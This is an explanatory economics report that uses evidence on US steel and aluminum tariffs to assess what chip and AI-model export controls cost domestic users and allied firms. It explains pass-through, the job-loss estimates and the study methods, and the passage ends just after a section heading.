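# What Chip and AI Model Export Controls Cost Domestic Users and Allied Firms: Lessons from Steel and Aluminum Tariffs

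## Tariffs, export controls and who pays for them

An import tariff is a tax that an importer pays on goods entering a country. An export control bans sending goods, software or technology to certain buyers or places, or requires a government license to do so. The United States has used both on national security grounds. It has taxed imported steel and aluminum since 2018, and since 2022 it has restricted sales, chiefly to China, of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. In June 2026 it briefly extended export controls to AI models themselves, requiring a company to get licenses before offering two of them to foreigners.

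Economists have studied closely how the metal tariffs affected American firms that buy metal. Much less evidence exists on what the chip and model controls cost American AI users, American chip firms and companies in allied countries, because the controls are newer and have changed almost every year. The tariff studies are an uncertain basis for forecasting those costs. A tariff on an input taxes the domestic firms that use it, whereas an export control stops domestic producers from selling abroad and charges domestic users nothing. Export controls may therefore not harm users as the tariffs did, or may harm them in a different way.

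### Two supply chains

Upstream firms make an input and downstream firms use it to make something else. For example, a steel mill sells sheet to a company that stamps car parts. That company sells the parts to a carmaker, which sells the car to a household.

Suppose imported sheet costs $1,000 a ton and the tariff is 25%. If the foreign mill holds its price, the American parts maker pays $1,250 and bears the whole tax. If the mill cuts its price to $900 to keep the customer, the duty is $225 and the parts maker pays $1,125. That is $125 more than before the tariff, so the parts maker bears a little over half of the tax. Economists call the buyer's share pass-through. Buying American metal only partly protects the buyer, because domestic mills can raise their own prices once imports cost more. Exposure also differs by metal. The United States imports about a quarter of its steel but around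 half of its aluminum, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*.

The parts maker must then raise its prices or accept a thinner margin, while its foreign rivals still buy untaxed steel. Tariffs on "derivatives", meaning goods that contain the metals, protect the parts maker from those rivals in the American market, but they also shift the cost to its customers and don't help its exports.

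The chip supply chain has more stages and spans more countries. Equipment makers such as Applied Materials in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands sell machines to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and have TSMC make them, with memory from suppliers such as SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. AI developers train and run models on it, and businesses and individuals use the models.

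An export control can block sales to forbidden customers at any point in this chain. An equipment maker loses a Chinese foundry as a customer, Nvidia loses a Chinese internet company, and a data center in Malaysia loses a Chinese tenant. The American cloud firm pays no tax as a result, and it might even gain for a while, since chips that cannot go to China are available to other buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, addresses this competition between buyers. It requires an exporter to China to certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not divert foundry capacity. But a chip designer that earns less abroad has less to spend on its next product, which may eventually hurt American users.

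### How the costs travel

Costs can reach domestic and allied firms through five channels. The main one for metal users is the input price, as in the example above. Export controls could raise or lower that price for AI users.

Lost sales most affect firms that export controls bar from selling. How long the loss lasts depends on backfilling, in which a foreign competitor takes over those sales. Metal users also lose sales, but indirectly, when tariffs raise their costs and price them out of a market.

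Governments facing tariffs or export controls can retaliate in ways that hurt firms uninvolved in the original measure. Canada answered the metal tariffs with its own duties on American steel and aluminum. China has responded to chip controls by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and by opening antitrust cases against American chip companies.

A temporary measure can have permanent effects if it breaks relationships between suppliers and customers. A customer who has paid to test and approve a new supplier, or to rewrite software for a different chip, has little reason to switch back when the rule changes.

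A license requirement can end a service outright, as the June 2026 order did for both Americans and foreigners. This loss of access has no real counterpart in metals. A tariff raises the price of steel, but anyone willing to pay can still buy it.

Unlike a plain export ban, a tariff brings in revenue, which offsets part of the cost to the country as a whole even though the parts maker receives none of it. Export licenses can come with a charge, however. In August 2025 the government approved sales of two modified chips to China on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a later charge on chip sales was instead a 25% import tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. That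 description does not cover chips that an American company imports for its own use.

### The legal tools

The steel and aluminum tariffs rest on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Under that law, the Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a good threaten to impair national security. If it finds that they do, the president can restrict them; otherwise the case ends, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents have since used the same power on cars, copper, lumber and, more recently, semiconductors.

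The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export licenses, administers chip and model controls. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. Changing the policy can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods.

Which chips need a license is a matter of arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the measure that BIS uses, total processing performance:

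TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

Here MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Nvidia's A100 performs about 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800, essentially the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

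A year later BIS replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so the A800 also needed a license. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. These redesigns affect any estimate of the controls' cost, because a seller can often keep part of its market with a weaker product that stays below the threshold.

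Other controls, such as the Entity List, apply to particular buyers. Exporters need a license to send controlled US goods to the foreign organizations on the list, which covers only the companies and subsidiaries that BIS has named. When the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

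Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020, after which any foundry using American tools needed permission to make Huawei's chips. A December 2024 version covers chip-making machines. It can apply to a foreign machine merely because the machine contains a chip from a plant whose main equipment derives from American technology (Faegre Drinker 2024). Nearly all modern machines contain such a chip. BIS exempted countries whose own controls match American policy, which gives allied governments a strong reason to adopt matching rules, but their firms lose sales whether or not they do.

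Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, as well as fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish. It is awkward for AI companies because their foreign engineers and many of their domestic customers are foreign nationals under the law.

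### The metal tariffs, step by step

- March 2002: President George W. Bush imposes "safeguard" tariffs of up to 30% on many steel products, under a law meant to give an industry temporary relief from imports. He lifts them in December 2003.
- March 2018: President Trump uses Section 232 to put 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum from most countries. Over the next four years the United States negotiates exemptions for several of them and excludes some products.
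- March 2025: The aluminum rate rises to 25%, and all country exemptions end.
- June 4, 2025: Both rates double to 50%, except for British metal, which stays at 25%. Ringel (2025), in *President Trump Hikes Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs to 50 Percent*, notes that goods already on their way got no exemption.
- August 2025: The Commerce Department adds more than 400 product codes for goods containing the metals.
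- April 2026: The tariffs begin to apply to the full value of such goods instead of their metal content, with lower rates for some and none for others.

The value of US steel imports fell 21% in 2025, to $25 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026). Aluminum imports fell by only 5%, which fits the country's heavier dependence on foreign aluminum.

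### The chip and model controls, step by step

- October 2022: BIS requires licenses to send the most powerful AI chips, and some chip-making equipment, to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds and extends the chip requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.
- December 2024: New controls cover high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and more equipment. BIS adds 140 organizations to the Entity List.
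- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule sorts the world into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries need no licenses, most others face limits on total computing power, and China and a few more face a presumption of denial. The rule also covers model weights, the numbers a trained model consists of, for the most advanced closed models.
- May 2025: After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
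- August 2025: BIS licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with the 15% payment to the government.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China its stronger H200, and BIS moves chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licenses, a point that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces to confusion over the abandoned Diffusion Rule.
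- June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. The company disables them for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount.
- November 19, 2026: A new rule requires licenses for chips that will give Chinese companies significant remote access, meaning computing power rented in a data center abroad. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

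Individual decisions in this sequence substantially changed what could be exported. Before the H200 announcement, the best chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the announcement cut this ratio to 3.54. But two months later Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

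### How economists measure the cost

Nobody can observe what a car-parts maker would have done without the tariff, so economists need a stand-in for that missing history. Difference-in-differences uses other firms or places. It compares the change over time among those that a policy hit hard with the change among those it hit less or not at all:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

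The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before it, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

Comparing more and less exposed counties does not give a national total for jobs lost. In a made-up example, two counties would each have 10,000 jobs without a steel tariff. With the tariff, the county full of parts makers loses 300 jobs, and 200 of those workers find jobs in the other county. The comparison gives −300 − 200 = −500, but the two counties together have lost only 100 jobs. The comparison can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out losses that both counties share. If the tariff raises prices everywhere and each county loses another 100 jobs as a result, the subtraction cancels those losses out. The method does measure well how much worse the exposed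 group did than the comparison group. To estimate the national effect, economists have to add a model of how workers, prices and spending adjust, and the total depends on that model's assumptions.

An event study takes its stand-in from expectations. For share prices, the researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then looks at the day of an announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

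Here α is the share's usual drift and β its usual sensitivity to the market. If a chip designer has no drift and a β of 1.5, its shares should fall 1.5% when the market falls 1% on the day of a new export rule. If they fall 6%, the abnormal return is −4.5%, or a loss of $45 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. That figure is investors' guess at the profits the company will lose over all future years. It leaves out losses to customers and workers, and it includes suppliers' losses only if the researcher studies their shares as well. If the rule pushes down the whole market, the benchmark falls too, and the estimate misses part of the rule's effect. If the news leaked the week before, the shares may barely move on the day.

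Researchers also use event studies for jobs and prices, plotting the gap between more and less exposed groups for each month before and after the policy. A gap that stays steady beforehand and widens afterwards is better evidence of the policy's effect than a single before-and-after comparison. But it still measures only the difference between groups, so it has the same limits for estimating the total effect.

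These methods work well for metals because many industries use steel in widely differing amounts and the tariffs took effect on known dates. They work poorly for chips because the controls fall on a handful of sellers, with Nvidia far larger than the rest, and no comparable firm was unaffected by the rules. The controls also came during an investment boom that was raising AI chip sales everywhere else. Customers in China had reason to stockpile before each expected tightening, which raises sales just before a rule and lowers them just after.

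## How metal tariffs raised costs and cut jobs in metal-using industries

A steel tariff raises the price of imported steel, which raises costs for firms that use it, such as car-parts makers. Those firms may then hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Economists can measure the effect on import prices closely because customs data give the value, quantity and duty for each product from each country. The effect on jobs is harder to isolate, and estimates of it vary much more.

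### The price at the border

American buyers bore almost all of the cost of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein compared products whose tariffs rose a lot with products whose tariffs rose little or not at all. Their main estimate, reproduced by Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026) in *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, is −0.01, which means that a tariff that added 10% to the buyer's price lowered the price the foreign seller charged by about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from zero.

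Steel was a partial exception because about half of the 25% tariff passed into American steel prices, according to research cited in Econofact's *Steel Tariffs and U.S. Jobs Revisited* (2020). That would make steel about 12.5% more expensive for a parts maker.

The 2025 tariffs were much larger. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, calculate that the average duty on all imports rose from 2.4% in 2024 to 9.6% in December 2025. On metals it rose from 4.1% to 24.2%, the biggest increase of any broad sector. To estimate pass-through, they track each product from each country month by month and compare those whose tariffs rose more with those whose tariffs rose less. In their baseline estimate, 90% of the tariff was passed on to American importers. Their estimates range from 80% to 100% depending on the controls and the time horizon. At 90%, a 50% tariff on a $1,000 ton of steel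 costs the importer $450 and the foreign mill $50. But the 90% is an average over all goods, and steel may again differ.

Azzimonti and Titcomb, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, get 98%. They measure the tariff by the duties importers actually paid, which were often far below the official rates. In May 2025 the official schedules implied an average tariff of 17.5%, but importers paid about half that, because some goods were exempt or already in transit and because buyers switched to countries with lower tariffs. Azzimonti and Titcomb acknowledge that their method uses the value of imports to calculate both the price and the tariff rate, so an error in that value can create a false link between the two. Their figure still lies within Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's range.

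Neither estimate covers what happens after the metal clears customs.

### Measuring each industry's exposure

Federal Reserve Board economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce have produced the most detailed estimates of how the tariffs affected manufacturers. In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs* (2019), they separate three ways a trade war can affect a factory and measure each industry's exposure to each one.

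Import protection is the share of the American market that new tariffs shield:

Protection = (imports of the industry's products under new tariffs) ÷ (domestic output + imports − exports)

Foreign retaliation is the share of the industry's output that runs into other countries' new tariffs:

Retaliation = (exports under new foreign tariffs) ÷ (domestic output)

Rising input costs take two steps, because an industry buys many inputs and only part of each comes from abroad. For every input j, the formula multiplies its share of the industry's costs by the share of its supply that consists of imports under new tariffs, then adds up the results:

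Input costs = Σ over j of [spending on j ÷ (materials + employee pay)] × [imports of j under new tariffs ÷ (domestic output of j + imports of j)]

Suppose steel makes up 30% of a parts maker's costs, and imports under new tariffs make up 20% of the country's steel supply. Steel under new tariffs then accounts for 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of the parts maker's costs. If aluminum is 5% of costs and 40% of its supply is under new tariffs, it adds another 2%, for a total of 8%. The calculation assumes that every industry buys foreign and domestic metal in the same proportion, because there are no data on which factory bought which.

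Metal-using industries had the largest shares of their costs covered by new tariffs. The share was 17.6% for makers of aluminum sheet and similar products, 8.4% for firms that make steel products from purchased steel, and 8.3% for makers of boilers, tanks and shipping containers. Primary aluminum smelters received the most protection, with tariffs covering 67% of their market, compared with 21% for steel mills. But steel mills were also among the industries most exposed to retaliation, which hit 6.9% of their output.

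These measures include how much trade the tariffs covered but not the tariff rate, so the 10% duty on aluminum counts as much as the 25% duty on steel. Flaaen and Pierce argue that this is reasonable because most of the covered imports eventually faced a 25% duty. This also means readers cannot infer the effect of a 50% tariff directly from the results.

### The regression

Flaaen and Pierce then ask whether employment in more exposed industries diverged from employment in less exposed ones. In simplified form, their equation is:

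y_it = γ_t × Protection_i + θ_t × InputCosts_i + λ_t × Retaliation_i + controls + δ_i + δ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the logarithm of employment in industry i in month t. The term δ_i absorbs permanent differences between industries, δ_t absorbs anything that affects all industries in the same month, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The controls allow industries that trade heavily to respond differently to events such as a stronger dollar. Each month has its own γ, θ and λ, which show when each effect appears. Flaaen and Pierce estimate the equation for 76 industries and run similar regressions for output and the prices manufacturers charge.

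One problem is that industries with high input-cost exposure were already adding jobs faster than others before the tariffs. Flaaen and Pierce remove that trend by subtracting the earlier change from the later one:

effect = (θ in summer 2019 − θ in spring 2018) − (θ in spring 2018 − θ in early 2017)

The result is the effect of the tariffs only if the earlier trend would have continued without them. If metal-using industries were going to slow down anyway, the result includes that slowdown too.

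### From coefficients to jobs

Flaaen and Pierce (2025) presented updated estimates in April 2025. The last column below shows each effect divided by its coefficient, which gives the exposure that the calculation assumes.

| Channel | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on manufacturing jobs | Implied exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import protection | 0.31 (0.17) | +0.3% | 1.0 |
| Rising input costs | −3.09 (0.87) | −1.8% | 0.6 |
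| Foreign retaliation | −4.48 (1.68) | −1.0% | 0.2 |
| Total | | −2.6% | |

A loss of 2.6% comes to about 320,000 jobs in a sector that employed some 12.5 million people.

The 2019 paper compares an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. For input costs, the coefficient was −0.463 and the effect was −1.1%, which implies a gap of 2.4 percentage points between the two industries in the share of costs under new tariffs. The later figure of 0.6 is a quarter of that, most likely because the newer calculation multiplies the share of costs by the 25% tariff rate. If so, a tariff that directly adds 0.6% to an industry's costs is associated with 1.8% fewer jobs.

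The 320,000-job figure comes from this comparison between industries and assumes that an industry with no exposure would have neither gained nor lost jobs. Flaaen and Pierce caution that their estimates omit economy-wide effects.

The estimates are also statistically imprecise. For input costs alone, the standard error implies a loss of between about 0.8% and 2.8% of jobs, and the gain from protection is barely distinguishable from zero. The estimated net loss has also grown with each revision, from 1.4% in the 2019 version to 1.8% in Flaaen and Pierce's revision of August 2020 and then to 2.6%. In all three versions, input costs caused the largest job losses and protection added too few jobs to offset them, a safer conclusion than any particular number of jobs lost.

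The price results are harder to interpret. In the 2019 version, the same gap in input-cost exposure was associated with a 4.1% rise in the prices that manufacturers charged, but a 25% tariff on 2.4% of costs raises total costs by only 0.6%. American mills raised their prices too, so metal users paid more for domestic as well as imported steel. In the parts maker's case, where a fifth of the steel supply is under tariff, 2.4 points of exposure would mean that steel makes up 12% of costs. If all of that steel became 12.5% more expensive, total costs would rise by 1.5%. That is still well below 4.1%, so part of the price rise probably had other causes.

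Prices moved as soon as the tariffs took effect in March and September 2018, but the job losses from input costs only appeared towards the end of that year. Flaaen and Pierce also find that industries with rising input costs hired fewer people, whereas those that faced retaliation saw more workers leave or lose their jobs. Output did not fall measurably in either group, which they attribute to record backlogs of orders that kept factories busy for a time.

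The losses spread beyond the factories to local labor markets. Across 3,131 counties, unemployment rose more where industries were more exposed to rising input costs, so other employers did not quickly hire the displaced workers. These were often the counties the tariffs were supposed to help, as the correlation between a county's protection and its exposure to rising input costs was 0.73.

### The part due to metals

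The 320,000 figure covers every tariff of 2018 and early 2019 and the retaliation that followed. Metals accounted for about $40 billion of the roughly $280 billion of affected imports, at 2017 values. Chinese goods made up most of the rest, along with washing machines and solar panels.

In *The Trade War Has Cost 175,000 Manufacturing Jobs and Counting*, Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ, two economists formerly on the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimate the job losses from the metal tariffs alone. They use a version of the 2019 paper's employment regression that measures exposure to each wave of tariffs separately. From the results for the March 2018 wave and the average importance of steel in manufacturers' costs, they calculate that the metal tariffs reduced manufacturing employment by 0.6%, or 75,000 of 12.5 million jobs. This figure includes only jobs lost to higher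 input costs, not those lost to foreign retaliation against the metal tariffs. The 175,000 in the title comes from the 2019 paper's estimate that all the tariffs together reduced manufacturing employment by 1.4%.

Cox and Russ took their 0.6% from the first version of the paper and have not updated it for the larger estimates that came later. If the metal tariffs' share of the input-cost effect stayed the same, the later estimates would raise the 75,000 figure to about 120,000, but that share may well have changed.

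Cox and Russ counted about 1,000 more jobs in steel mills by November 2019, or one for every 75 lost. Revised figures show a larger gain. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives carried in June 2025, Justin Fox used them to find that steel mills had added 6,300 jobs by July 2019, of which 3,800 remained in February 2020. With the February 2020 figure, the ratio falls to about 20 jobs lost for each one gained. Even this ratio assumes that the tariffs created all of the new steel jobs, though steel employment also depends on demand and on technology that lets mills produce more with fewer workers.

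Metal users could ask the government for exemptions from the tariffs. According to Econofact, hundreds of companies filed nearly 100,000 requests over the steel tariffs, and about a third were still pending in December 2019.

### The tariffs of 2025

Researchers have not found clear job losses from the larger tariffs of 2025. The Chicago Fed's *The Short-Run Employment Effects of the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (2026) covers 57 industries, of which 18 are in manufacturing. It defines an industry's tariff cost as the duties on its imported inputs, as a percentage of everything it spends on inputs. Protection is the share of the domestic market that imports supply, multiplied by the tariff rate. The regression is:

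excess job growth = a + b × (rise in tariff cost) + c × (rise in protection) + d × (foreign-born share of workers) + u

Excess job growth is the average monthly rate from April to December 2025 minus the average over the preceding five months. The foreign-born share is included because immigration policy changed at the same time and could have affected the same industries.

Across all 57 industries, b, the coefficient on tariff cost, was close to zero. In manufacturing it was −0.150, so each extra percentage point of tariff cost was associated with monthly job growth 0.15 points lower. The coefficient on protection was similar in size but positive, at +0.139. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

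This result is consistent with the one for 2018 and 2019. Spread over 15 months, Flaaen and Pierce's estimates imply roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points less monthly job growth for each point of added cost. The Chicago Fed's manufacturing estimate is about the same size, though the two studies define costs a little differently. It is also far less precise, with a margin of error from about −0.54 to +0.24. Eighteen industries over nine months are too few to separate the effect of higher costs from that of tariff protection, especially because industries with larger cost increases also tend to have more protection. The Chicago Fed also notes that firms may cut overtime and temporary staff before permanent jobs.

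At the Richmond Fed, Azzimonti and Titcomb looked for effects on local labor markets. They calculate protection and input costs for each industry much as Flaaen and Pierce do, but multiply by the change in the tariff that importers actually paid. For each of 3,108 counties they then average across industries, weighted by employment:

county exposure = Σ over i of (jobs in industry i ÷ all jobs in the county) × (exposure of industry i)

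Unemployment fell more in counties with more tariff protection. Rising input costs had no significant effect on unemployment, but they were associated with a drop in the share of people working or looking for work. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can miss some of the damage. All these effects were tiny. In counties with more than 500,000 jobs, where unemployment averaged 4.3%, the tariffs lowered it by about 0.03 percentage points.

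The outcome may have been milder partly because few countries other than China retaliated in 2025. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal find that most American exports faced no new tariffs. In Flaaen and Pierce's estimates for 2018 and 2019, retaliation accounted for more than a third of the net job loss. The Chicago and Richmond studies leave out retaliation, so they would also miss any losses it caused.

Both studies also cover all of the 2025 tariffs together. The only evidence on steel alone is prices and job counts, without a comparison group. S&P Global (2026) put the US price of hot-rolled coil, a basic form of sheet steel, at $1,201.50 a metric ton in late May 2026. That was 31% more than when the tariff doubled to 50% a year earlier, and more than twice the Southeast Asian price of $571. The tariff cannot explain the whole gap, because a 50% duty would raise the price of Asian steel to only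 about $857 before freight. A broader government index of steel mill prices rose 13.3% in the year to April 2026.

Steelmakers have used the higher prices to invest and are partway through about $50 billion of capital spending. But steel mills employed 84,300 people in March 2026, down slightly from 84,500 a year earlier. Total manufacturing employment stayed flat at about 12.6 million. Parts suppliers and metal fabricators negotiated with their customers over who would bear the higher costs. Builders also complain about higher steel prices, but S&P Global attributes most of the recent decline in nonresidential construction to the end of projects encouraged by Biden-era subsidies.

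### The steel industry's reply

Supporters of the tariffs dispute that metal users lost jobs. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *National Security Tariffs on Steel Are Working Without Causing Job Loss*, published in June 2021, compares employment in 2018 and 2019 with the two years before. Employment rose 3.8% among makers of fabricated metal products, 4.1% in machinery, 4.3% in electrical equipment and appliances, and 4.8% in transportation equipment. It also rose 3.8% among steel and aluminum producers. Production in the main steel-using industries held steady, and steel is well under 10% of the cost of even steel-intensive products.

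These figures are compatible with a job loss, because those industries might have grown faster without the tariffs. If an industry's employment grew 4% but would otherwise have grown 5%, the tariffs reduced its employment even though it added jobs. Cox and Russ's estimated loss of 0.6% is small enough to be hidden by growth rates like these.

The choice of years further weakens the comparison. Manufacturing employment grew strongly in 2017 and through much of 2018, then stalled. If an industry had 100 workers in 2016, 102 in 2017, and 104 in both 2018 and 2019, its average for the last two years would be 3% above its average for the first two, even though growth stopped in 2019, when Flaaen and Pierce find that the effect of input costs set in.

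Fox instead examined the 14 industries in which iron and steel made up more than 20% of purchased inputs, excluding those that the tariffs directly protected. Employment in these 14 industries rose 2.3% between December 2017 and December 2024, while total US payroll employment rose 7.7%. Seven of the industries gained jobs and seven lost them. Some of the biggest gains had obvious causes unrelated to steel prices, such as a construction recovery and a boom in warehouses for online shopping.

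Fox's benchmark, total payrolls, is loose because it includes services that steel prices hardly affect and that may have grown faster than factories for other reasons. Flaaen and Pierce's approach is better because it compares manufacturing industries with each other. Its weakness is assuming that metal users' faster growth before 2018 would have continued. The Alliance for American Manufacturing could reasonably challenge that assumption, but listing industries that grew does not show it is wrong.

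The Alliance also argues that some steel plants would have closed without the tariffs, causing large layoffs. If so, counting only new steel jobs understates the benefit. Cox and Russ partly allow for this and suggest that the tariffs may have saved a few thousand existing jobs, which would still leave the gain far below 75,000.

### What buyers pay for each job

Another way to judge a tariff is to divide its cost to buyers by the number of jobs it creates. In *How Many Manufacturing Jobs Will Trump's Tariffs Create?*, Hufbauer and Zhang (2025) estimate that high tariffs cost American consumers more than $200,000 a year for each job they shift from services to manufacturing. Their estimate is for tariffs in general, not metal tariffs specifically.

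A rough calculation for steel gives a higher figure. The 2018 steel tariff covered imports worth $27.7 billion at 2017 values, according to Flaaen and Pierce. If American buyers bore half of the 25% duty, they paid about $3.5 billion a year more for the same steel. Steel mills had added 6,300 jobs by July 2019, so the added cost was about $550,000 a year per job. By early 2020, 3,800 of those jobs remained, which raises the figure to about $910,000.

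Buyers cut back on imports when prices rose, which makes these figures too high. On the other hand, the calculation attributes every new steel job to the tariff and leaves out the higher prices charged by American mills, which supply most of the country's steel. It also leaves out jobs lost at firms that use steel.

Tariff revenue and domestic producers' gains offset much of this cost for the country as a whole. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that the net effect of all the 2025 tariffs was between a loss of 0.13% of GDP and a gain of 0.10%, depending on whether foreign sellers lowered their prices.

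## Why job losses outlasted the 2002 steel tariffs

President George W. Bush's steel tariffs of 2002 lasted less than two years, but many steel users did not recover when steel became cheaper again. Research on the episode suggests that this was because plants that had closed stayed closed and foreign customers who had found other suppliers did not come back.

The 2002 steel tariffs are a better test of lasting damage than the 2018 tariffs because they targeted only steel, no country retaliated before they ended, and several years passed before the financial crisis disrupted the data. Steel users also had to absorb most of the cost. In a US International Trade Commission survey that EconoFact cites, fewer than one in five steel-using firms managed to pass any of the increase on to their customers.

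### What happened in places that used steel

Lake and Liu (2025), in *Local Labor Market Effects of the 2002 Bush Steel Tariffs*, ask whether employment fell more in places that depended on steel. They compare 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work, from 1993 to 2008. In a draft of the article, Lake and Liu (2022) define a zone's exposure as:

exposure = Σ over i of τ_i × Σ over j of [s_ij × (output of j ÷ workers in j) × (zone's workers in j ÷ all workers in the zone)]

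Here τ_i is the tariff on steel industry i, and s_ij is the amount of that industry's steel used to produce a dollar of industry j's output, including steel contained in other inputs. The s_ij values come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry.

Suppose a parts industry produces $200,000 of output per worker and uses $25 of steel for every $100 of output, or $50,000 of steel per worker. If it employs 5% of a zone's workers and the steel tariff is 20%, the zone's exposure is 0.20 × $50,000 × 0.05 = $500 per worker. The published version uses the duties the tariffs would have raised on 1998 imports. A separate measure of each zone's protection is based on local steel production.

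Lake and Liu then compare, for each year, how much employment had changed since 2000 in exposed zones and in other zones. They control for permanent differences between zones, anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and competition from Chinese imports. The published version also controls for older duties on steel from particular countries.

*Tariffs and local labor markets* (American Economic Association, 2025) finds that, from 2001 onwards, the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing fell more in zones that were more exposed. The effect was stronger in steel-intensive industries and small in the rest of manufacturing. In the draft, the gap between more and less exposed zones stayed about the same from 2003 until at least 2007, and the 2008 estimate is too imprecise to add much.

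Steel employment did not rise in zones that made steel, even though the industry's profits grew from 20.8% of sales in 2001 to 33.1% in 2004. The tariffs may still have saved some jobs. Fox (2025) points out in *Why Steel Users Don't Complain More About Tariffs* that steel employment fell more slowly after 2002 than in the two years before.

Exposed zones also lost steel-intensive plants and did not regain them. Lake and Liu suggest that the cost of opening a plant explains why. An existing factory can stay open as long as it covers its running costs, but a new one must also earn back the cost of building it. So two bad years can close a factory that would not be worth rebuilding when steel becomes cheap again. The data are counts of plants in each zone, so they don't show whether a missing plant closed or never opened.

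Total local employment barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the displaced workers found other jobs. Steel-intensive industries, as the draft defines them, employed only 1.9% of the working-age population in 1998. If these industries had lost a tenth of their workers and none had found new jobs, the overall employment rate would have dropped by 0.19 percentage points. The draft finds no sign that employers outside manufacturing expanded to hire the displaced workers.

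In Lake and Liu's draft, the job losses faded within a year or two of the tariffs' removal in zones with more college graduates but persisted in those with fewer. Zones that had few steel-using jobs to begin with showed no measurable loss.

### How much of the decline to blame on the tariffs

The draft estimates that manufacturing's share of employment fell more between 2000 and 2003 in zones at the 75th percentile of exposure than in zones at the 25th. The difference equals 36% of the average zone's total decline in the detailed results, though the draft's headline figure is about 40%. Because this figure compares more and less exposed zones, it is not the share of the national decline that the tariffs caused. For steel-intensive industries alone, the figure is about 110%.

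The published version confirms the effect's direction and persistence, but the 40% figure appears in neither its abstract nor the American Economic Association's summary. Changes to the design could also alter the figure. The online appendix, Lake and Liu (2024), gives more weight to populous zones and raises the threshold for a steel-intensive industry from $5 of steel per $100 of output in the draft to $7.50. The 40% is therefore best treated as a result of the draft only.

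A bigger doubt is that more than half of the 2003 effect was already present in 2001. In the draft, the coefficient on exposure is −11.64 for 2001, −20.24 for 2002 and −22.08 for 2003. Lake and Liu count 2001 as part of the tariff period because Bush requested the steel investigation that June. But their employment data come from the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, which counts workers in mid-March, three months before the request. By Lake and Liu's own account, the request surprised the steel industry. By March 2001, manufacturing was already shrinking and a recession was beginning. If the downturn hit steel-using industries harder than others, it caused part of the apparent tariff effect and part of its persistence.

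### Three counts of the jobs lost

Estimates of the number of jobs that the 2002 tariffs cost range from 26,000 to 200,000.

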